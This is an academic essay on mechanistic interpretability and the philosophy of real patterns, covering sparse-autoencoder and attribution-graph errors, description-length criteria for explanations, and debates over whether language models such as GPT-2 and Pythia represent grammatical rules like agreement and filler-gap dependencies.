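In a middle layer of each Gemma model, the rest of the error, which the linear formula could not predict, stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the two parts of one autoencoder's error. These left about 54 per cent of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59 per cent in the unpredictable part. The unpredictable part therefore also contains some features, though these percentages do not establish that the new features would save more bits than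 it takes to describe them.

Dictionaries for Gemma 3, a later family of models, also leave sizeable errors. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports the errors of dictionaries with 8,192 features, tested on COCO, a data set of captioned pictures. With 32 active features, the residual was 0.277 for the model with 1 billion weights and 0.280 for the one with 4 billion. With 128 active features, the residuals fell to 0.201 and 0.215. The paper presents such residuals as small, while Engels and colleagues call what autoencoders leave unexplained "dark matter".

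### Errors in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features influence one another and the model's next token on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but have features that reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward parts. Their largest dictionary for a small 18-layer language model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent.

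Such errors can add up over many layers, as they did in the compact proofs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the real outputs in the 18-layer model with the reconstructions, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not raise the score.

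To study one prompt, researchers add the missing amounts back as fixed numbers, so that the result matches the model exactly. These numbers appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no causes in the graph.

The share of a graph that depends on error nodes varies with the measure used. One example graph for the 18-layer model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so it is missing 20 per cent by the first measure and 39 per cent by the second. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes with some explained inputs, while the replacement score counts only complete explanations. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the shortfall in the replacement score measures the influence of paths that run through error nodes.

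Error nodes also rest on the assumption, probably false, that the error stays fixed when an experimenter changes a feature. The real error depends on the network's activations and would usually change too. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of such changes in the graph's model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, perhaps partly because the errors were held fixed.

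The errors are not always spread evenly, either. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. They attribute this to the prompt being unlike ordinary text. If they are right, some of the failures fall into a class that can be described, and the average error of 21.7 per cent is a poor guide to that class.

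### Whether the remainder is noise

We can call the remainder "noise" in Dennett's sense without further evidence. Saying that the remainder contains no pattern is a much stronger claim, and Chaitin's result makes it impossible to prove in general. The weights and the input also determine a network's errors exactly, with no element of chance.

Researchers can still show something more limited, such as that larger dictionaries of the same kind don't reduce a particular error, as Engels and colleagues found over the range of sizes they tested. Fitting a curve to the errors of increasingly large dictionaries can give a level at which the error flattens out, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this level describes the fitted curve and doesn't prove that every method must leave as much error. A forum post, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, says that newer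 autoencoders have brought no progress in understanding the error, which "might even be irreducible".

Interventions give a better reason to call a remainder noise. The remainder that Nanda and colleagues removed from the network that adds modulo 113 was noise with respect to addition, because the network did no worse without it. Autoencoder errors are not noise by this test. When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into Gemma 2, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so Gemma 2 evidently uses some of the information that the dictionary leaves out.

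One description may capture what another misses, as with the ozone lines in old spectra of starlight. Some important features in Haiku's addition graphs stand for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95. Ameisen and colleagues note that the waves Kantamneni and Tegmark used to describe GPT-J cannot describe these features, and that this would be consistent with some of the error in that account. The two groups studied different models, so this is only a suggestion. Still, "noise" in language models so far mostly means what a particular dictionary has not described, so a reported error should be read together with the kind and size of dictionary that produced it.

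### Description length as the aim

Sparse autoencoders use sparsity as a proxy for a short, understandable description. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers explicitly aim to minimize description length whenever they split a network into parts.

A compositional interpretation starts with a network represented as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with the function that each box computes. It assigns explanations to both the boxes and the functions, and the two must agree, so a box's label has to match what the box does. Each box's explanation must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct its function within a tolerance ε, so "a mathematical function" is too vague.

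Because researchers have the network's exact weights, Gauderis and colleagues propose fixing the permitted error ε in advance and then looking for the shortest explanation. They do not minimize the combined length of the explanation and its corrections. Like Ayonrinde and colleagues, they leave the choice of ε to the user.

Because nobody can easily measure the length of an explanation in human terms, they replace it with a sum:

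L = L_rep + L_int

The representation complexity L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the functions of the boxes. The interpretation complexity L_int is the number of bits needed to translate those functions into human concepts, and it plays much the same role as the length of the interpretation in Millhouse's criterion.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest statement of the explanation is never longer than L. They also give a parsimony criterion for redrawing the diagram without changing what the network computes. L stays the same or falls if and only if L_rep decreases by at least as much as L_int increases, which follows almost directly from the definition of L as a sum.

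The guarantee is limited because if a new diagram computes exactly the same function and we interpret functions as before, the explanation of the whole network doesn't change. The new diagram only shortens the process of deriving it from the parts. That can still be valuable, since people usually want an explanation they can check part by part.

Every shorter diagram will satisfy the criterion only if the code gives shorter descriptions to diagrams that are easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues hope to find such a code because of a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behavior of a system that has explanatory knowledge. They stress that their proofs do not assume this conjecture, but the proofs also give no way to check whether a particular code ranks diagrams as people would.

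The paper's only test is a calculation for an invented linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 numbers. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs that share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, with the colour output disconnected from that step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

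The last diagram is the shortest of the three and also separates the animal from the colour, so here compression and understanding go together. But we can shorten it further by multiplying the two linear steps in the animal's path into one, which leaves 7 boxes and wires and 128 weights, or 1,136 bits. The new diagram computes the same answers but omits an intermediate step that the original classifier performs. We could prevent this by requiring every original box to have a counterpart in the new diagram, but according to Gauderis and colleagues, this would also exclude regularities that span several components.

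## Grammar in language models: the realist's and the eliminativist's objections

Long before anyone trained a language model, linguists knew that English verbs agree with their subjects. This rule takes far fewer bits to state than a feature dictionary, and it predicts most of a good model's choices between "is" and "are". But nobody has found a mechanism in a language model that applies the rule without error. A realist would conclude that the model does not really have the rule, and an eliminativist would stop describing the model in grammatical terms. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) use Dennett's definition of a real pattern to argue against both.

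### Grammar without an exact mechanism

Futrell and Mahowald set out the dispute with two invented characters. Norm works on formal theories of grammar, and Claudette wants to build a machine that can talk. In 1968 they both expect his theories to help with her machine. By 2025 she has machines that talk fluently, but their design seems to have nothing to do with his theories. Some linguists infer that such machines are irrelevant to human language, and some engineers infer that the theories were a mistake. Futrell and Mahowald disagree with both groups. They think grammatical structure is a real pattern that a system can show without having it built in.

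They expect the processes behind a model's choice of verb to be messy and varied, and to match notions such as "grammatical subject" only very noisily. They still think explaining the choice requires those notions. Someone who gives up these notions resembles the aliens in one of Dennett's examples, who predict human behavior perfectly from atomic physics but have no concept of belief or desire. The aliens can calculate that a clump of atoms will move toward a coffee shop, but they don't know that the person wants coffee, so they have to start again from the atoms for the next customer.

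Futrell and Mahowald cite results for GPT-2 on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The model gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in every case with a plural subject and in 79 per cent of cases with a singular subject. People produce the right verb in 85 per cent of such sentences. Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences, half of them with singular subjects. Listing the model's choices takes 1,000 bits. The agreement rule gets about 105 of them wrong, and correcting these takes about 485 bits, so the rule is a real pattern in the choices by a wide margin. Adding that every error follows a singular subject reduces the corrections to about 371 bits.

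Futrell and Mahowald want researchers to look for the mechanisms behind patterns in behavior, in both networks and brains, and say that finding them may be the grand challenge of cognitive science. But they count the patterns as real in the meantime, since the mechanisms may turn out to be irreducibly complex.

To show what linguists could learn from a mechanism in a language model, Futrell and Mahowald imagine finding a neuron that is positive exactly when one word c-commands another. Roughly, a part of a sentence c-commands its neighbour on the same branch of the sentence's tree, and everything inside that neighbour. In "The boy saw himself", "the boy" c-commands "himself". Such a neuron would be good evidence that the relation is useful for processing English and that a network can learn it with little built-in knowledge of language. They stress that no real experiment would give such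 a clean result. If a search found nothing, the method might be at fault, language models might not use c-command, or people might not use it either.

### Moving a gap from one construction to another

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) reports an experiment on sentences such as "I know who the man liked". We understand "who" as the object of "liked", although English objects normally follow the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap.

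They used seven constructions with gaps and paired each sentence with a similar one without a gap. The word or punctuation mark in brackets is the continuation they expected. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308 for both kinds |
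| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) | 308 for both kinds |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
| Restrictive relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
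| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

Many theories of grammar treat these gaps in largely the same way. To find out whether language models do, Boguraev and colleagues intervened on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. For each word from the filler onwards, and after every layer, they looked for one direction in the hidden state that carries the information that a gap is coming. The intervention replaces the base's hidden state b with

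b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here s is the hidden state on the source, a is a direction of length 1, and s·a is how far s extends along a. Suppose a state had only two numbers, with the base b = (1, 2), the source s = (5, 1) and a = (0.6, 0.8). The base extends 2.2 along a and the source 3.8, so the intervention moves the base 1.6 along a, to (1.96, 3.28), and changes nothing at right angles to a.

A program fitted each direction on 200 sentences and their partners while the model's weights stayed fixed. If the source is "I know who the man liked" and the base is "I know that the man liked", the intervention should make the model predict a full stop instead of "him". To test for a shared mechanism, the researchers fitted directions on six constructions and applied them to the seventh.

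They also applied the directions to two control tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used verbs such as "ran", which take no object, so a sentence can end after "Last night some man ran", just as it can after a gap. If the directions only made the model end the sentence, they would work on this control too.

The score is a log odds ratio, which measures how far the intervention shifts the odds toward the source's continuation. Boguraev and colleagues took the best layer for each word and averaged over 400 new sentences. They analysed the results with a regression, and its coefficients give these expected scores for the smallest model:

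| Word | Same constructions, same kind of filler | New construction, same kind of filler | Same constructions, other kind of filler | New construction, other kind of filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| Noun ("man") | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

"Other kind of filler" means that the direction came from sentences about people and was tested on sentences about things, or the reverse. With natural logarithms, a score of 3.97 at "the" multiplies the odds by about 53, and a score of 2.45 by about 12. A direction therefore loses much of its effect in a new construction, but the controls still scored significantly lower at every word.

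We can't convert these scores directly into a share of wrong predictions or a number of bits. If the odds of a full stop against "him" were 1 to 100 before the intervention, for example, multiplying them by 12 would still leave "him" far more likely.

Overly flexible maps are little concern here, because each map is a single direction fitted without examples of the test construction. However, Boguraev and colleagues use other tasks in the same trained models as controls, and do not report a comparison with untrained models.

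At the filler itself, switching between people and things reduced the score more than moving to a new construction did. This is surprising because whether the filler is a person or a thing plays no role in the usual account of English gaps.

In a further experiment, the researchers fitted directions on one construction at a time. Directions fitted on frequent constructions tended to work on other constructions too, while rare constructions tended to respond to directions fitted on others. The researchers suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in training for models to develop separate mechanisms for them, so models reuse the mechanisms for similar, more common constructions.

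There were two exceptions. Restrictive relative clauses are the most frequent construction, but their directions did not transfer widely. Topicalization is one of the rarest, but it responded weakly to directions from other constructions, though *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) gives it as an example of a construction that mainly receives transfer. Boguraev and colleagues point out that both constructions differ grammatically from most of the others, and they found more transfer between constructions that share features such as the type of filler. Grammatical difference is therefore a plausible explanation for the exceptions, but it has not been well tested because there were only seven constructions.

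They also tried directions from short sentences on longer ones such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked for the first few words, lost much of their effect at "said", and gradually recovered toward "liked". If the model applied a single procedure for gaps in every clause, we would expect more consistent results.

According to Boguraev and colleagues, the models may have the human rules but apply them noisily, or the rules may be fuzzy in people too. They say they cannot tell from their findings which is right. The sentences they used were all in English and came from templates.

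### Fodor's objection as a demand for a circuit

According to Dennett, Fodor would not accept that folk psychology reveals anything real merely because it finds a pattern amid noise. Fodor would also require a hidden process that contains the pattern in pure form, with the noise coming from elsewhere, such as slips in performance or mistakes by the observer. Dennett's bar codes meet this condition because his program specifies perfect bars and then adds the wrong dots.

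For a language model, this would require a circuit, meaning a set of neurons and attention heads that together carry out a computation. "The model has the agreement rule" would be true only if some circuit identified the subject's number correctly in every sentence and made it available at the verb. Any wrong verbs would have to result from interference by other parts of the model.

Researchers can test this by switching off everything outside the proposed circuit, which should remove the errors if the realist is right. The network that adds modulo 113 comes close to passing, since it did slightly better when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except its five main frequencies. Grammar in language models has not passed so far. In pythia-1b, for example, parts outside the small set that Yao and colleagues identified also carried some of the signal.

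The results on gaps also fit poorly with a realist's expectation of one exact circuit, because such a circuit should work the same way whether the filler is a person or a thing. A realist could propose separate circuits for people and things, or for different groups of constructions, and the real mechanism may well be divided in a similar way. But each additional circuit makes the description longer, and researchers would still have to find it.

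Dennett answers that order can appear without a pure version of it underneath. In another set of frames, he scattered black dots around five evenly spaced centres, so that darker areas faded gradually into lighter ones. A window three dots high then landed repeatedly at random places on the frame, and each time the dots inside it took the majority colour. Three independent dots have a black majority 78 per cent of the time in an area where 70 per cent of the dots are black, but only 22 per cent of the time where 30 per cent are. Repeating the process therefore makes dark areas darker and light areas lighter, until the frame looks much like bar code, although no step uses a rule about ten black dots followed by ten white ones.

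He thinks regularities of thought may arise in a similar way. Evolution and learning favour well-designed behaviour, and a system can come to follow a good rule without containing a statement of it, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles without representing them. Training might likewise lead a language model to follow rules of grammar without containing statements of them.

Dennett admits that a close look at the edges of the bars would reveal which process made them, but says it can be rational to ignore this and use the simpler description. That is fair for someone betting on the next dot. But the difference between processes matters to a researcher who wants to know how a model handles gaps, because that question is about the process itself.

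### Whether brains would pass

In their reply to commentators, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald argue that the realist's standard is too strict. Under that standard, linguistic competence requires a circuit that "clearly, losslessly, and exactly implements a certain function", and they expect researchers to find no such circuit in a large network or in a brain. Brains spread their computations over many cells, and many of those computations are approximate, so by this standard people would lack grammar too.

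This is a good reply to someone who agrees that brains contain no exact circuit but still credits people with grammar. It is weaker against Fodor, who expected sentences in a language of thought to be written in the brain. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), one of the commentaries, also says that human language rests on a computational system in the mind that recursively builds hierarchical structures. Someone who holds this view can answer that brains would turn out to contain an exact circuit. Futrell and Mahowald's claim about brains is partly a prediction, and it would be wrong if neuroscientists found such a system working without error.

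Not every linguist who builds formal theories requires a circuit that matches what the theory postulates. Futrell and Mahowald quote the generative linguist David Adger, who compares the things his theories postulate to quarks. Linguists accept them because they give the best explanation, without knowing exactly what they correspond to among the things we can currently observe.

Even if a language model and a brain both lacked exact circuits, they might still work in very different ways. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, thinks language models are good candidates for tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. As Futrell and Mahowald report, he compares sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, with dolphins, which use echoes. The comparison illustrates that similar success can come from different mechanisms.

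Futrell and Mahowald answer with what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. A solution to a hard problem has to satisfy many constraints at once, so there are probably few solutions, and different systems are likely to arrive at similar ones. Sorting a list is easy and has dozens of known solutions. Vision is hard, and networks trained to recognize objects resemble the visual system in several respects. Futrell and Mahowald argue that language is more like vision. Resnik doubts this because language breaks down into very distinct subproblems.

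### Millière's case for looking further

Raphaël Millière is sympathetic to the real patterns account, but according to the reply, he thinks Futrell and Mahowald may undersell what research on mechanisms can achieve. He expects it to test, "in unprecedented detail, which algorithms statistical learners converge on". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly argues that models trained in plausible conditions and tested carefully can help evaluate linguistic hypotheses. Futrell and Mahowald share the enthusiasm but suspect that we may have to accept less than clear-cut answers about which algorithm a model uses.

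The studies of arithmetic give Millière some support, because they used interventions and close measurements to distinguish between algorithms that produce the same answers. But researchers later had to revise the clock account, even though it described tiny networks that only add.

The experiment on gaps shows that some direction carries information about a gap across constructions. It does not identify an algorithm, because it does not show how the model computes that information from "who" or how later layers turn it into a preference for a full stop. Millière's view is therefore mostly a claim about future work, and Boguraev and colleagues' results neither confirm it nor count against it.

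### A neat theory on top of a messy system

In *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman outline how philosophers of science use the idea of real patterns. They object that Futrell and Mahowald may have got the idea backwards. The reply reports Nefdt and Ladyman's comparison with the Game of Life, which has a simple, exact rule at the bottom and complex patterns above it. In Futrell and Mahowald's account of language, the system at the bottom is messy and the theory above it is neat.

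Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief. We can still use beliefs to predict what people will do.

Dennett's definition supports this answer because it requires only that the pattern shorten the description, not that the underlying system be simple. Ladyman himself treats the gas laws as a normal scientific pattern, though they are also much neater than the systems underlying them.

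But the comparison with the Game of Life reveals a weakness in the case for grammar. We can derive a glider's movement from the rule for cells, but nobody can derive subject–verb agreement from the weights of GPT-2. Without such a derivation, the neatness of a grammatical theory might come from the linguists who idealized the data rather than from anything in the model. Interventions on new constructions help to address this worry, because linguists' idealizations cannot make a hidden state respond to an intervention.

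### In the language, in the behavior or in the network

Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether linguistic patterns are in the language or in the head. In a separate paper, *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, they argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language insofar as they capture its modal structure. Modal structure concerns what can and cannot happen as well as what does. For example, English allows countless sentences that nobody has ever written and rules out others.

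On Dennett's definition, a pattern is a pattern in some data, so the answer to "Where is the grammar?" depends on the kind of data. The agreement rule shortens the description of English text whether or not a machine has learned it. It also shortens the description of GPT-2's choices between verbs. To say that the rule holds inside GPT-2, we need a third kind of data, such as the results of interventions on hidden states.

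Language models are trained to predict text, and good prediction requires a compressed representation of what came before. Futrell and Mahowald argue that if grammatical structure is real, it is part of what makes this compression possible. They cite the physicist Stephen Wolfram's example of 3227/555, which is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating forever. Anyone who notices the repetition can tell that the millionth decimal place is a 4 without calculating the others. Wolfram thinks language models succeed because language contains structure that allows similar shortcuts.

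The argument gives a good reason to look for grammar in a language model, but it does not show that the model represents grammar. A learner can exploit a regularity differently from the person who describes it, as Llama-3.1-8B does with the months of the year.

Behavior alone can mislead in a similar way. Futrell and Mahowald mention that a simple model based on counts of short word sequences does fairly well on parts of a standard grammar test. Its success there is not evidence that it represents subjects or clauses.

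Controlling a model's training text provides better evidence. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. This text fits equally well with a rule that verbs agree with the subject and a rule that they agree with the nearest noun. When tested on sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the networks preferred the verb that agreed with the subject. The grammatical rule is therefore projectible to a kind of sentence that was absent from the training text, though this result does not establish the mechanism.

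The case for grammar is therefore strongest for English text, good for the behavior of models, and more limited for their internals, because Boguraev and colleagues found transfer well above the controls but clearly incomplete. Noise also means something different in each case. In text it includes people's slips of the tongue and typing errors, in behavior it is the model's wrong verbs, and in the network it is the part of an intervention's effect that grammar does not predict.

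### The eliminativist's objection

Dennett explains that Churchland admires the predictive power of folk psychology but expects neuroscience to replace it, except perhaps in everyday life. The corresponding view about language models is that researchers will eventually describe them using features or circuits that bear little resemblance to subjects, verbs and gaps. Futrell and Mahowald find a version of this view among engineers who think that linguistic theory was on the wrong track and that we should rebuild it on neural networks.

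They also discuss the more pessimistic view that no short description will replace the old one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point about a network that detects pedestrians when he said that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". In their 2025 case against mechanistic interpretability, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that nobody may be able to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand it.

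Hinton's argument is convincing if we want simple rules that match the network's performance. Programmers tried for decades to write such rules, for grammar as well as for vision, and failed because there were too many exceptions. But a real pattern may have exceptions. If half of the pictures contain a pedestrian, a rule that matches 80 per cent of the network's yes-or-no answers saves about 28 per cent of the bits needed to record them. The rule would describe a real pattern in the answers, but it would be far too unreliable for a self-driving car.

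Hendrycks and Hiscott's statement is about explaining a whole model. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, and no short text could reproduce that much arbitrary detail. Many short descriptions could still each cover a small part of what the model does, as the agreement rule does. Such a collection would not be enough for anyone who needs to know everything a model might do, and for that purpose the pessimists may well be right.

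### Dennett's reply applied to networks

Dennett calls Churchland's expectation a hunch. A lower-level description will predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise. A complete description of the brain would in principle predict all of it, but would be enormously cumbersome. If the new pattern is hardly shorter than a list of every detail, people will have no reason to switch. Dennett does not rule out a better system that is also practical, but he offers to discuss the odds with anyone who wants to bet on one.

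This reply needs some adjustment for networks, because the complete lower-level description already exists and using it often takes little computation. Pythia-1.4b needs roughly three billion additions and multiplications per token, which an ordinary computer can perform in well under a second. Someone who only wants to know which verb the model prefers can run it and will make no errors. Dennett's aliens would need far more computation to make their predictions from atoms.

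Grammar lets us generalize to other models and to sentences we have not tried, which we cannot do by running one model on one sentence. Boguraev and colleagues found similar results in three models with different weights. At "the", directions applied to a new construction with the same kind of filler have expected scores of 2.45, 2.56 and 2.29 in the models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. One description in terms of fillers and gaps covers all three models, although each would need its own list of weights.

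### Evidence for and against each side

A circuit that handles agreement or gaps on its own would strongly support realism. When researchers switch off the rest of the model's contribution to the task, errors should become rarer or disappear. The circuit should also work for both people and things, in new constructions, and in sentences with several clauses. Any failures in these cases should come from identifiable interference. A search that finds no such circuit is weaker evidence against realism, since the method may have missed it. Realism would become hard to defend if better methods kept finding more parts that each contributed a little, but no small set that was accurate by itself.

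To show that grammar is dispensable, an eliminativist would need a description that is shorter than the grammatical one and leaves no predictions that adding grammar would improve, including predictions about interventions. Better prediction alone is not enough, because by Suñé and Martínez's test only a simpler pattern can make another one dispensable. A dictionary with millions of features may predict a model's choices more accurately than the agreement rule, but it is far more complicated, so it doesn't make the rule dispensable.

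Grammatical notions may also change gradually. Futrell and Mahowald report that Papadimitriou and colleagues found a graded representation of subjects in BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT represented the subjects of active verbs with objects more clearly as subjects than those of passive verbs or verbs without objects. If further work confirms this, a description of the model should replace the yes-or-no category "subject" with a scale. Linguists who already treat grammatical categories as graded would see this as a correction to grammar rather than a reason to abandon it.

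The results on gaps currently fit the middle position best. Directions carry over to new constructions better than to the controls, which an eliminativist would not expect. The kind of filler also matters more than it should if, as some realists expect, there is one exact circuit. But these experiments used template sentences and looked for only one direction at a time. If a search over several directions removed the difference between fillers that refer to people and those that refer to things, the realist's case would improve. If directions from untrained models, or directions unrelated to fillers, transferred equally well, there would be much less evidence that the grammatical description applies inside the network, though it would still describe the model's word choices.
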